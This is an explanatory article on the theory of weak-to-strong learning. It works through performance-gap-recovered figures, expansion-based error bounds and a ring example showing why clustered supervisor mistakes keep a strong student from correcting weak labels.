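# Why clustered supervisor errors defeat neighbourhood-based correction in weak-to-strong learning

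## What does it mean for a student model to correct its supervisor?

In weak-to-strong learning, a capable machine learning model, the student, learns a task from labels provided by a less capable supervisor. The supervisor can be a smaller model, a hand-written rule or a person. It labels each input in a training set, for example by marking a film review as positive, choosing the best chess move or picking the better of two chatbot replies. Some of these labels, which most papers call weak labels or pseudolabels, are wrong. The student trains on them without access to the true labels, which researchers then use to score both the student and the supervisor.

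The setting took its current form at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which was motivated by a question about safety. Developers steer chat models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs human raters prefer. This method depends on raters who can tell good outputs from bad, and that becomes a problem once a model writes, say, a million lines of code that no person can check. In 2023 nobody could test human supervision of such a model directly, so Burns and colleagues ran an analogous experiment with a small model in place of the human.

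They fine-tuned a small pretrained model (trained it further on a specific task) on true labels and used it to label a fresh set of examples. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those weak labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on true labels and called the resulting score the ceiling. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 language datasets with two possible answers each, chess puzzles, and reward modelling (predicting which chatbot reply a person will prefer).

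The student is pretrained on huge amounts of text before it gets any labels for the task, so it may already have learned much of what the task requires. Burns and colleagues hoped that the supervisor would only have to draw out abilities the student already had.

### Correction and how to measure it

A student corrects its supervisor when its error against the truth is lower than the supervisor's on the same inputs. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), an analysis of linear regression, writes this condition as a strict inequality between the two errors. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) call this pseudolabel correction and distinguish it from coverage expansion, where a student succeeds on inputs the supervisor left unlabeled. Only correction requires the student to disagree with the supervisor's answers.

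To express how much correction has occurred, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose a supervisor is right on 60% of test inputs and a student model reaches 90% after training on true labels, a gap of 30 points. If the same model reaches 75% after training on the supervisor's labels, it has closed 15 of those points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. PGR would be zero if the student ended at 60% and 100% if it ended at 90%. It can also be negative, and a student at 54% would score minus 20%, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the same set-up, gives matching the supervisor as the worst case.

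PGR is a net figure, so it does not show which mistakes the student corrected. On 100 inputs, the supervisor in the example makes 40 mistakes and the student makes 25. The student may have corrected 15 of the supervisor's mistakes, copied the other 25 and added none. Or it may have corrected 25, copied 15 and made 10 new ones. PGR is 50% either way. If there are only two possible answers, the rate of agreement between student and supervisor distinguishes the two cases, at 85% in the first and 65% in the second. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was consistently high, often noticeably above the supervisor's own accuracy. Agreement can exceed that accuracy only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes, because agreement on correct answers alone cannot exceed it.

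PGR also credits the student with whatever it could do before training. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the supervisor was a language model with one billion parameters that averaged 43.1% on five sets of multiple-choice questions. A model from the same family with 13 billion parameters averaged 73.8% with no training on the task, 74.7% after training on the small model's labels, and 81.2% after training on true labels. By the formula above, PGR is about 83%. *Trust Functions* measures recovery from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the supervisor's, which gives 12%. The student was far more accurate than its supervisor, but the supervisor's labels contributed very little to that difference.

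In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap on language tasks when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, but students usually recovered only around 10% on reward modelling. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired a half-billion-parameter supervisor with a four-billion-parameter student on a chat preference task. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. A team of automated research agents then reached 0.97. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods at production scale, it gained half a point, which was within noise. A high PGR for one pair of models on one task is therefore weak evidence that the method will work elsewhere.

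### Why one would expect the student to copy

Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce its disagreement with the weak labels, so wherever the supervisor is wrong, the student lowers its loss by repeating the wrong answer rather than correcting it. Burns and colleagues conclude that, with plain training on weak labels and infinite data, a student that can represent the supervisor's function exactly should copy it perfectly, mistakes included, and so have a PGR of zero.

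Language models do approach this limit. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports experiments on models trained on other models' outputs. A student larger than its teacher did better than the teacher only while the amount of teacher output was limited. With enough teacher output, in runs of up to 512 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the student's prediction error rose again and eventually matched the teacher's. The larger model can represent any function the smaller one computes, and once it has trained on the teacher's outputs over enough of the input space, it reproduces that function everywhere.

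Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out a similar pattern in linear regression, with a student that has the same capacity and training rule as the teacher. The student outperforms the teacher only when the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range, whose limits depend on the noise and the structure of the inputs. The student learns too little of the true signal with fewer labels and inherits the teacher's noise with more.

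So if correction happens, something must be preventing the student from copying. Candidates in the literature include limited data, early stopping, a penalty on large parameters, and a student whose internal features can't represent the supervisor's mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account of this last mechanism for students that fit a linear function to fixed features. Such a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that its features can express and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two imagined worlds. The student beats them in the first, with an error of 3, and does worse in the second, with an error of 6. The results differ only because the largest component of the supervisors' error falls outside what the student can represent in the first world but not in the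 second.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although larger models have more capacity to store them. Capacity alone therefore does not determine whether a student corrects its supervisor either.

### A two-word rule for film reviews

Lang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple supervisor whose mistakes are easy to trace. It labels a film review positive if the review contains the word "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. For their experiments on IMDb reviews, they used a version that counts both words and labels the review according to whichever occurs more often.

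Such a rule is right more often than not, but it makes obvious mistakes. It labels the film review "the creature is horrible and I loved every minute" negative and "an incredible waste of two hours" positive.

Whether a student corrects these mistakes depends on what kind of student it is. A bag-of-words classifier receives only the counts of the words in a review and gives each word a weight. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. This fully satisfies the training objective by reproducing the rule, mistakes included. Another student is a linear classifier trained on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model that turns a passage of text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. This student could not match the rule exactly, and in the experiments it was more accurate than the rule on negative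 reviews, though not on positive ones.

### Random slips and systematic mistakes

The rule gives the monster fan's review the same wrong label every time. Much of the older theory of label noise instead assumes a supervisor whose label for the same input can vary.

That theory sorts mistakes by what their probability depends on. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) traces the categories to Rubin's work on missing data, and *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) defines them in terms of annotation. Noise is "completely at random" when the chance of a wrong label depends on neither the input nor its true class, as when a tired annotator presses the wrong key. It is "at random" when the chance depends only on the true class. It is "not at random" when the chance depends on the input itself, as with examples that people find hard to classify.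 According to the same paper, random slips are probably easy to fix, and mistakes on hard examples are harder.

The reason is averaging. Suppose an annotator labels a hundred near-identical positive reviews and presses the wrong key one time in ten. About ninety get the right label, so a student that gives all hundred the same answer will settle on the right one, and more reviews make that majority more secure. Under the two-word rule, however, every extra copy of the monster fan's review gets the same wrong label.

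*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that the simpler assumptions often fail in practice because labelling errors depend on the particular example. Burns and colleagues say their own weak labels have errors of this harder kind. Lang and colleagues doubt that "noise" is the right word when the supervisor is a rule or a model, since the chance of a mistake on any given input is then either zero or one.

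A student can still correct a systematic mistake. Repeating the same input does not help, but a different input with much the same content may get a different label. Another fan of the same film might have written "the creature is incredible, a joy from start to finish", which the rule labels correctly. If the student treats the two reviews as similar, the correct label on one is evidence about how to label the other.

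### Representations and neighbourhoods

Which inputs a student treats as the same kind of thing depends on its representation, the internal features by which it encodes an input. In practice, this is a long list of numbers, like the coordinates of a point, and inputs with similar lists lie close together. The bag-of-words representation has one number for each word in the vocabulary, and in it the two fans' reviews lie well apart because the only words they share are "the creature is". In a representation built around meaning, they should lie close together.

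The neighbourhood of an input is the set of inputs that count as similar to it. Lang and colleagues give two definitions of this set. One includes every point within some distance of the input in a chosen representation, and the other, for text, includes all fluent paraphrases of the input. Their theorems hold for any definition in which similarity is symmetric.

These two notions explain how a student can correct its supervisor. A student that gives neighbouring inputs the same label cannot copy a mistake without also getting the neighbours wrong. If most of the neighbours carry correct labels, copying the mistake loses more agreement with the supervisor than it gains, so the student does better even on the training objective by labelling the input correctly. Lang and colleagues prove this under a condition called expansion, which requires the relevant sets of inputs to have large enough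 neighbourhoods.

The explanation depends on where the mistakes fall. Suppose the student's representation places sarcastic reviews close together, so that "an incredible waste of two hours" sits among dozens of other complaints that use "incredible" in the same way, and the rule mislabels nearly all of them. Each mislabelled review then has mostly mislabelled neighbours, so a student that treats similar inputs alike is likely to learn the wrong label for the whole group. Adding a second supervisor would not help if it also mislabelled sarcastic reviews.

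Two things can go wrong when the supervisor's mistakes fill a region of the student's representation, or when every available supervisor makes the same mistakes. The proof may stop applying, so correction is no longer guaranteed, or the student may learn the mistakes. Losing the guarantee does not mean the student fails, because a student can be right for reasons that have nothing to do with neighbours. In the experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, for example, the 13-billion-parameter model was 30 points ahead of its supervisor before it had trained on any weak labels.

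## How do correctly labelled neighbours correct a mistake?

Consider four positive film reviews that mean nearly the same thing. One is the monster fan's review, which the two-word rule labels negative. The other three praise the film in similar terms but contain "incredible", so the rule labels them positive. A student training on these labels could treat the group in several ways:

| Student's labels | Disagreements with the rule | Same label for all neighbours? | True mistakes |
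|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the rule | 0 | No | 1 |
| All four negative | 3 | Yes | 4 |
| All four positive | 1 | Yes | 0 |

A consistent student, which gives neighbours the same label, has to choose between the last two rows. If it fits the weak labels as closely as it can, it will label all four reviews positive, overriding the mistake.

This works because the mistake has enough correctly labelled neighbours. "Enough" is harder to define for a whole dataset, because mistakes can share neighbours. Suppose ten positive reviews are mislabelled negative and all have the same three correctly labelled neighbours. A student that labels the whole group consistently will copy all ten mistakes, because labelling the group negative contradicts only three of the supervisor's labels, while labelling it positive contradicts ten. Expansion accounts for shared neighbours by comparing the size of a set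 of inputs with the size of its neighbourhood.

### Expansion within a class

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of the argument that applies to self-training, where a model trains on labels that an earlier model predicted. The earlier model acts as the supervisor, and the proof doesn't require it to be weaker than the student.

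Their neighbourhoods are defined by changes to an input that should not affect its class, such as cropping an image or shifting its pixel values slightly. Two inputs are neighbours if some changed version of one is identical to some changed version of the other. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains the members of V and all their neighbours.

Let P_i(V) be the share of class i that falls in V. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V with P_i(V) ≤ a also satisfies

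P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c × P_i(V), 1}

For example, if a = 0.2 and c = 5, any set containing 4% of the class must have a neighbourhood containing at least 20% of the class. The condition applies to every set up to size a, so no region that small can be isolated.

The argument also needs neighbours to belong to the same class, since otherwise a consistent student would spread labels from one class into another. Wei and colleagues call this condition separation. They use μ for an upper limit on the share of inputs whose true class changes under some allowed transformation, and they expect μ to be very small.

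The neighbourhoods can be tiny. In one example, each class is a round cloud of points (a Gaussian distribution) in a space with many dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, two points count as neighbours if they lie within 0.01 of each other, whereas two random points from the same class lie about 1.4 apart. The class still satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion because the cloud has a standard deviation of only 0.01 along any one direction, so a step of that length reaches a substantial new part of the class.

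In practice, a training set may therefore contain no pairs of neighbours. Expansion is a condition on the whole population of possible inputs. Correctly labelled training examples are linked to mislabelled ones by the student's consistency on the inputs between them, most of which it never sees, and do not literally outvote them. Wei and colleagues first prove their theorem for the population, then extend it to finite training sets using standard results on generalization.

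### The self-training theorem

Let ā be the largest share of any class that the supervisor mislabels. Theorem 4.3 of Wei and colleagues assumes that

- ā < 1/3,
- the classes satisfy (ā, c̄)-expansion for some c̄ > 3, and
- the classes are separated, with the limit μ defined above.

The bound uses c = min{1/ā, c̄}. The student minimises

(c + 1)/(c − 1) × disagreement + 2c/(c − 1) × inconsistency − supervisor's error

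Here disagreement is the share of inputs on which student and supervisor give different labels, and inconsistency is the share for which some allowed transformation changes the student's answer. The student has no influence on the last term. Any student that minimises this quantity satisfies

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × supervisor's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Since 2c is greater than c + 1 whenever c is above 1, one inconsistent input adds more to the student's objective than one disagreement with the supervisor. If the student copies a lone mistake while labelling its neighbours correctly, it avoids one disagreement but makes at least one input inconsistent, so copying the mistake raises the objective.

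The theorem requires c to be above 3 because at c = 3 the factor 2/(c − 1) equals 1, which would allow the student to be as inaccurate as the supervisor. Since c can't exceed 1/ā, the supervisor must also mislabel less than a third of every class. If it mislabels 20% of each class, c can be at most 5. With c = 5 and perfect separation, the student's error is at most 10%. If μ is 1%, the limit rises to 12.5%.

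Larger neighbourhoods increase c. In the Gaussian example, Wei and colleagues triple the radius of the allowed shifts and obtain (0.16, 6)-expansion. For a supervisor that mislabels 16% of each class, this gives a limit of 6.4% when μ is zero. But larger neighbourhoods are also more likely to reach into another class, which increases μ.

Wei and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a picture of a mistaken region next to a correctly labelled region with at least c − 1 times its mass. By definition, the mistaken region's neighbourhood has at least c times the region's mass and includes the region itself. Removing the mistaken region therefore leaves correctly labelled inputs with at least c − 1 times its mass.

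This compares the two regions as wholes, but a student might copy only some of the mistakes, and the proof has to rule that out too. For example, suppose the supervisor mislabels 200 reviews in a class of 1,000 positive reviews, c is 5, and the student is perfectly consistent. Suppose also that the student disagrees with the supervisor on exactly 200 reviews, as a student that was always right would.

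Now imagine that this student copies 80 of the mistakes:

1. Those 80 reviews have a neighbourhood of at least 400 reviews. At most 200 of these are mislabelled, so at least 200 have correct labels.
2. The student is consistent, so it gives those 200 neighbours the same wrong answer. The supervisor labelled them correctly, which makes 200 disagreements.
3. The student also disagrees with the supervisor on the 120 mistakes it did not copy.

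That makes at least 320 disagreements, which contradicts the assumption of 200. The same contradiction arises whenever the student copies more than 50 mistakes. If it copies 50, it corrects 150, so it can disagree with at most 50 of the supervisor's correct labels. It then makes at most 100 mistakes in total, or 10%, as in the theorem. Wei and colleagues sketch their proof in this simplified setting, and the full proof allows for some inconsistency.

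### Expansion from correct labels to mistakes

Wei and colleagues' objective contains c, so whoever trains the student has to know how strongly the data expands. Lang and colleagues instead put c in the error bound, so one can train the student on the weak labels without knowing c. They also define expansion differently.

Within one class, the inputs that the supervisor labelled correctly form the correct part, and those it labelled wrongly form the mislabelled part. The supervisor's error rate α is the mislabelled part's share of the two combined. Lang and colleagues assume that α is above zero and below one half. In the class of 1,000 reviews, the correct part has 800, the mislabelled part has 200 and α is 0.2.

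Expansion runs from the correct part to the mislabelled part. Let U be a set of correctly labelled inputs that makes up more than a fraction q of the correct part. Under (c, q)-expansion, every such U in a certain family (described below) satisfies

share of the mislabelled part in N(U) > c × share of the correct part in U

Suppose c is 0.8 and U contains 600 of the 800 correctly labelled reviews, or 75%. Its neighbours must then include more than 60% of the 200 mislabelled reviews, or more than 120. If a student labels all 600 correctly and gives their neighbours the same labels, it also labels those mislabelled reviews correctly.

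In this definition, c compares two shares, and the proof assumes it is at most 1. So a c of 0.8 means strong expansion here, although the self-training theorem requires c to be above 3.

Theorem 4.1 of Lang and colleagues then gives, within the class,

student's error ≤ 2α/(1 − 2α) × P(student inconsistent) + disagreement + α(1 − 3c/2)

P(student inconsistent) is the probability that the student labels at least one neighbour of an input differently from the input itself. The theorem requires that the expansion hold with q < ¾(1 − 2α) and that the probability that the student disagrees with the supervisor or is inconsistent be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

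For the 1,000 reviews, take a student that is never inconsistent and disagrees with the supervisor on 20% of them. If c = 0.8, the preconditions require q to be below 0.45 and the disagreement to be at most 0.32, which it is. The bound is

0 + 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.16

The student makes at most 160 mistakes where the supervisor made 200, so the theorem guarantees correction. The margin is narrow, because at 24% disagreement the bound reaches 0.2 and no longer guarantees any improvement. At 20% disagreement, the guarantee requires c to be above two thirds.

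Lang and colleagues obtain this formula by simplifying a tighter one, which gives 0.10 for the same numbers. Counting also gives the tighter figure. Suppose the student is right on a share s of the 800 correctly labelled reviews. By expansion, it is also right on at least a share 0.8s of the 200 mislabelled ones, so it disagrees with the supervisor on at least 800(1 − s) + 160s reviews. Since it disagrees on 200 reviews in total, s must be at least 0.9375, and the student gets at most 50 of the correctly labelled reviews wrong. The other disagreements, at least 150, are corrections, so it copies at most 50 mistakes and makes at most 100 errors on the 1,000 reviews.

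Lang and colleagues also restate the self-training result in these terms, for comparison with their own. In the self-training version, the expansion runs the other way, from mislabelled inputs to correctly labelled ones, and c must exceed α/(1 − α). For the 1,000 reviews this threshold is 0.25, and a c above it means that any large enough set of mistakes has more correctly labelled neighbours than members. Their own theorem can apply with any c above zero, but a small c gives a bound too weak to guarantee correction.

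### How consistent the student has to be

Both theorems depend on consistency. An imitator has zero disagreement with the supervisor, and lower disagreement lowers the bound. But if the reviews expand with c = 0.8 and q = 0.4, the imitator can be consistent on at most 40% of the correctly labelled reviews. A larger consistent set would have mislabelled neighbours that the imitator would have to label correctly, and it repeats the supervisor's labels instead. It is therefore inconsistent on at least 480 of the 1,000 reviews, more than the 320 that the preconditions allow, so the theorem does not apply to it.

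A single odd paraphrase is enough to break the requirement that every neighbour of an input get the same label. Lang and colleagues relax this requirement by counting an input as consistent if at most a fraction η of its neighbours get a different label. They then need a stronger form of expansion, in which neighbourhoods stay large even after removing a fraction η of the connections, weighted by probability.

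Suppose the student gives a random neighbour a different label 1% of the time on average. If η is 0.25, at most 4% of inputs can fail the relaxed standard, and the bound for the 1,000 reviews rises from 0.16 to about 0.19. If η is 0.1, up to 10% can fail, and the bound rises to about 0.23. This is above the supervisor's error, so the bound no longer guarantees an improvement. A small amount of inconsistency can therefore remove the guarantee unless the stronger expansion holds.

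Wei and colleagues build consistency into the training objective, which penalises a student whose answer changes under an allowed transformation. Lang and colleagues instead treat consistency as a property that a trained student may or may not have, because students often correct their supervisors without any special training for it.

### Which sets have to expand

The most important assumption in the theorem of Lang and colleagues is that certain sets U expand. These are only the sets that a student of the chosen type can produce, each made up of the correctly labelled inputs on which some such student is both right and consistent. If every subset of the correct part had to expand, the condition would often fail. For example, no positive c would be possible if the correctly labelled reviews with no mislabelled neighbours made up more than a fraction q of the correct part. Under the theorem's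 condition, those reviews are a problem only if some student is right and consistent on exactly that set.

This restriction also makes it possible in principle to estimate expansion from a finite sample. The condition then depends jointly on the data, the supervisor's mistakes, the neighbourhoods and the student, and redefining the neighbourhoods alone cannot make every student qualify.

The bag-of-words student that copies the two-word rule is inconsistent if neighbours are paraphrases, because its answer changes whenever a paraphrase replaces "horrible" with "incredible". If two reviews are instead neighbours only when they have the same count of "horrible" and the same count of "incredible", the student is perfectly consistent, because its answer depends only on those two counts. But the rule's answer also depends only on those counts, so a correctly labelled review never has a mislabelled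 neighbour in its own class. Expansion therefore fails completely, and the theorem does not guarantee any correction.

At the other extreme is co-training, a setting that Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell analysed in 1998. Each input has two parts, such as the words on a web page and the links that point to it. The supervisor uses only one part and the student only the other. Within each class the two parts are statistically independent, so nothing the student sees indicates where the supervisor is likely to be wrong. Lang and colleagues count two inputs as neighbours if they look the same to the student, and they show that c is then 1, q is 0 and the student is automatically consistent. Their tighter bound becomes

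student's error ≤ (disagreement − α)/(1 − 2α)

Blum and Mitchell proved this bound. If the supervisor's error is 20% and the student disagrees with the supervisor on 20% of inputs, the student makes no mistakes. If they disagree on 26% of inputs, the student's error is at most 10%.

Real supervisors and students rarely use entirely separate information. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) proposes a source of expansion that doesn't require this, which it calls overlap. An overlap input contains both a pattern that the supervisor can use and a harder one that only the student can. For example, a review might contain the word "incredible" and also describe in detail why the film works. The supervisor labels it correctly because of that word, and the student can learn from it to recognise other detailed positive descriptions, including those the supervisor mislabels.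 According to the paper, learning from these inputs produces the expansion that Lang and colleagues assume.

These results all give sufficient conditions, so a student that violates them may still correct its supervisor in another way. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse one such way in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. They study image-style networks with a linear supervisor and a two-layer, nonlinear student, and follow the student through training by gradient descent. The inputs combine label-dependent signals of varying difficulty with label-independent noise. When data is abundant, the student corrects the supervisor's labels early in training, but they observe that training for too long can then make the student worse. When data is scarce, the student overfits, and whether it still generalizes better than its supervisor depends on how much data it has. They explain these results by which features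 the student learns and when, without requiring mislabelled inputs to have correctly labelled neighbours.

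## What breaks when the mistakes sit together?

Both theorems rely on mislabelled points having correctly labelled neighbours. Even for a fixed number of mistakes, the number of such neighbours depends on where the mistakes are.

### Twenty wrong labels on a ring

Take 100 inputs arranged in a ring, all of the same true class. Two inputs are neighbours if they lie at most two steps apart, so each has four neighbours. The supervisor labels 80 correctly and 20 wrongly, an error rate α of 0.20. Compare three arrangements of the mistakes:

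- Scattered: every fifth input has a wrong label.
- Row: 20 consecutive inputs have wrong labels.
- Island: the same 20 inputs have wrong labels, but nothing links them to the other 80, so they are neighbours only of each other.

Neighbourhood voting gives each input the label that the supervisor assigned to most of its group of five (the input and its four neighbours). In the scattered arrangement, every mislabelled input has four correctly labelled neighbours, so the vote corrects its label 4 to 1. Every correctly labelled input has exactly one mislabelled neighbour, so its label stays the same. The vote fixes all 20 mistakes and adds none.

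The input at each end of the row has two correctly labelled neighbours and two wrongly labelled ones. Its own label is also wrong, so the wrong label wins 3 to 2. The next input in has one correctly labelled neighbour, and the 16 in the middle have none. The vote corrects none of these labels, and repeating it doesn't help. On the island, every vote is unanimous.

The vote fails on runs of mistakes much shorter than 20. It corrects two adjacent mistakes, because each has three correctly labelled neighbours, but it doesn't correct a run of three.

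### How strong a consistency penalty has to be

A vote looks at one small group at a time. A trained student fits all the labels together, so a small inconsistency in one place can pay for a lot of agreement elsewhere. Suppose the student minimises

disagreement + λ × inconsistency

where inconsistency is the share of inputs with at least one neighbour that the student labels differently, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

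The truthful student labels all 100 inputs correctly. It disagrees with the supervisor on 20 of them and is never inconsistent, so its total is 0.20 in every arrangement. The imitator never disagrees, so its total is λ times the share of inputs whose weak label differs from a neighbour's. That share depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement of the 20 mistakes | Inputs with an oppositely labelled neighbour | Mistakes the vote fixes | Truthful student has the lower total when |
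|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 100 | 20 | λ > 0.2 |
| Row | 8 | 0 | λ > 2.5 |
| Island | 0 | 0 | never |

When the mistakes are scattered, copying one removes one disagreement with the supervisor but makes five inputs inconsistent, the mistake and its four neighbours. When the 20 mistakes sit in a row, copying them all removes 20 disagreements and makes only eight inputs inconsistent, four at each end. A student that copies only part of the row never does better than both the truthful student and the imitator.

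Any run of four or more mistakes produces eight inconsistent inputs, however long it is, so the λ required to correct it grows with its length, from 1.25 for a run of 10 to 5 for a run of 40. A student that copies the mistakes is penalised for inconsistency only near the edges of the cluster, but it avoids disagreeing with the supervisor throughout the cluster. On a ring of 1,000 inputs with 200 consecutive mistakes, λ would have to exceed 25, although the supervisor is still wrong only 20% of the time.

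The objective that Wei and colleagues use limits this penalty. Its weight on inconsistency is 2c/(c + 1) times its weight on disagreement, which is between 1.5 and 2 when c is above 3. It also counts an input as inconsistent only if the student's answer changes under an allowed transformation, and these transformations reach half as far as neighbourhoods do. On the ring they reach one step, so copying the row makes only four inputs inconsistent, and the ratio would have to exceed 5 for the truthful student to score better. The imitator therefore scores better under their objective. Their theorem does not apply here because the ring violates its expansion condition. A run of 20 inputs has a neighbourhood of 24, which is a growth factor of 1.2, and the theorem requires more than 3.

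Larger neighbourhoods help. If inputs up to three steps apart count as neighbours, copying the row makes 12 inputs inconsistent, and the truthful student wins once λ exceeds about 1.7. The simple vote would fix the row only if neighbourhoods reached 20 steps in each direction, so that each mistake's 41 votes included 21 correct ones. Widening the neighbourhoods does no harm here because the ring has only one class.

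### A consistent imitator rules out expansion

The theorem of Lang and colleagues requires correctly labelled sets to have mislabelled neighbours. For the 1,000 reviews, this meant an imitator had to be inconsistent on many inputs. The same definitions also show when expansion is impossible, though the derivation below is not a result in their paper.

Suppose training could produce the imitator. Let U be the set of correctly labelled inputs at which the imitator is consistent, and suppose U makes up more than a share q of the correct part.

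1. The imitator is right on U, since it repeats correct labels there, and it is consistent on U by definition. U is therefore one of the sets that the theorem requires to expand.
2. If an input in U had a mislabelled neighbour of the same class, the imitator would give that neighbour the supervisor's wrong label. It would then be inconsistent at that input, which contradicts the choice of U. So no input in U has a mislabelled neighbour.
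3. The share of the mislabelled part in N(U) is therefore zero. Expansion requires it to be greater than c times U's share of the correct part, and no c of zero or more satisfies that.

In the row, the imitator is consistent at 76 of the 80 correctly labelled inputs, or 95%. The theorem limits q to at most 0.45 when α is 0.20, so expansion fails. On the island, the imitator is consistent at all 80, and expansion fails for the same reason.

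In the scattered arrangement, the imitator is consistent nowhere, so U is empty. Each mistake has four correctly labelled neighbours, and each correctly labelled input has one mislabelled neighbour. Any k correctly labelled inputs therefore have at least k/4 mistakes among their neighbours. Since there are 80 correct labels and 20 mistakes, this is at least as large a share of the mistakes as the k inputs are of the correct labels. So the expansion condition holds for every c below 1, which is as strong as the definition allows, whatever students are available.

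The student need not be an exact imitator to do damage. If a student is right and consistent on a set of correctly labelled inputs, it must also be right on their mislabelled neighbours. For every student that training could produce, as long as this set is larger than q, c must therefore be smaller than

share of mistakes the student corrects ÷ share of the correct part on which it is right and consistent

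Suppose one available student copies half the supervisor's mistakes and is right and consistent on 95% of the inputs the supervisor labels correctly. Then c is below 0.53. With a supervisor error of 20%, the tighter formula of Lang and colleagues guarantees that a student disagreeing with the supervisor on 20% of inputs improves on it only if c is above about 0.57. The truthful student disagrees on 20% of inputs, so it loses this guarantee because a different student could have copied half the mistakes.

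The relaxed theorem, which lets a student differ from a fraction η of an input's neighbours, has the same problem. If an imitator is consistent by this standard, at most a fraction η of its links lead to mistakes. Expansion must still hold after those links are removed, but then nothing connects the set U to the mislabelled part, so the same derivation applies.

On the ring, the relaxation can remove the guarantee even for the scattered arrangement. Each correctly labelled input there has one mislabelled neighbour out of four, so if η is 0.25, the imitator counts as consistent at all 80 correctly labelled inputs and expansion fails for every c. These mistakes count as scattered only if η is below 0.25.

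### Expansion measured on film reviews

Between full expansion and none there is a range, and Lang and colleagues tried to place the film reviews in it, with paraphrases as neighbours and the SentenceBERT classifiers as students:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Measured c, from correct labels to mistakes | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the supervisor | 12% | 29% |
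| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The student figures are the worst of five training runs. On positive reviews, c would have needed to be about 0.56 for the tighter formula to guarantee any improvement. The actual value was lower, and the student did slightly worse than the rule.

They also measured expansion in the opposite direction, from mistakes to correct labels. In numbers of reviews, the worst set of mistakes they found among the negative reviews had about 1.4 times as many correctly labelled neighbours as members, while the worst set among the positive reviews had only about two-thirds as many neighbours as members. So some of the rule's mistakes on positive reviews sit together, at least when paraphrases define the neighbourhoods.

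These estimates could be too high or too low. Lang and colleagues could not feasibly find the exact worst-expanding set, so they trained many students on different samples and took the lowest value, which can miss a worse set and make c look too large. They also generated one neighbour for each review, which can undercount the links and make c look too small.

### What is left of the bound

When expansion fails, one can still write down the bound of Lang and colleagues with c set to zero. Their tighter formula becomes

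student's error ≤ disagreement + α

and the simplified formula adds a further term for inconsistency, which only makes it looser.

A student can be wrong on an input only if it disagrees with the supervisor there or the supervisor is wrong there, so its error rate is at most its rate of disagreement with the supervisor plus the supervisor's error rate, α. Lang and colleagues call this the trivial bound, and it holds for any student on any data, whether or not the data expand. It can never show that the student has a lower error rate than the supervisor, because disagreement + α is never below α.

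For the row, the bound limits the truthful student's error to 0.40 and the imitator's to 0.20, even though the truthful student's actual error is zero. Without expansion, the bound is lowest for the student that copies the supervisor completely.

The self-training theory ends up in the same place. The main condition of Wei and colleagues fails on all three arrangements, the scattered one included, because it requires every small set to expand and takes no account of where the mistakes are. However, they also prove a weaker version that looks only at subsets of the mistakes. Every subset holding more than a share q of the data must have more correctly labelled neighbours than members, by some fixed margin. The student's error is then at most

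2 × (q + inconsistency) + disagreement − supervisor's error

provided the share of inputs on which the student either disagrees or is inconsistent does not exceed the supervisor's error plus that margin.

The scattered mistakes meet this condition with q = 0, since each has four correctly labelled neighbours of its own. The truthful student's bound is 0 + 0.20 − 0.20, or zero. In the row, all 20 mistakes together have only four correctly labelled neighbours, so the condition can hold only if q is at least 0.20, which exempts every subset of the mistakes. With q = 0.20, the bound becomes disagreement + 0.20 + 2 × inconsistency, which is the trivial bound plus an extra term.

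A student trained on the row need not copy it. Suppose only two students are available, one that labels the whole ring correctly and one that labels it all wrongly. Both are perfectly consistent, and training selects the correct one because it agrees with the supervisor far more often. The theorem of Lang and colleagues applies to this pair, but the correctly labelled inputs have only four of the 20 mistakes as neighbours, so c is just under 0.2 and the bound is about 0.34. That is higher than the supervisor's error of 0.20, while the student's actual error is zero.

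The gap arises because the proof uses each neighbourhood only once, so it counts only the two mistakes at each end of the row, which neighbour correct labels. A perfectly consistent student has to label those four correctly, then their neighbours, and so on until the whole row is correct.

### Clusters and islands

A chain of neighbours connects a cluster to the rest of its class, but not an island. A student that is consistent at every input must give the same label to all inputs connected by such a chain, however long it is. On the ring with the row of mistakes, the student must therefore give all 100 inputs the same label. It disagrees with the supervisor on 20 inputs if that label is correct and on 80 if it is wrong. So full consistency corrects a cluster inside a connected class.

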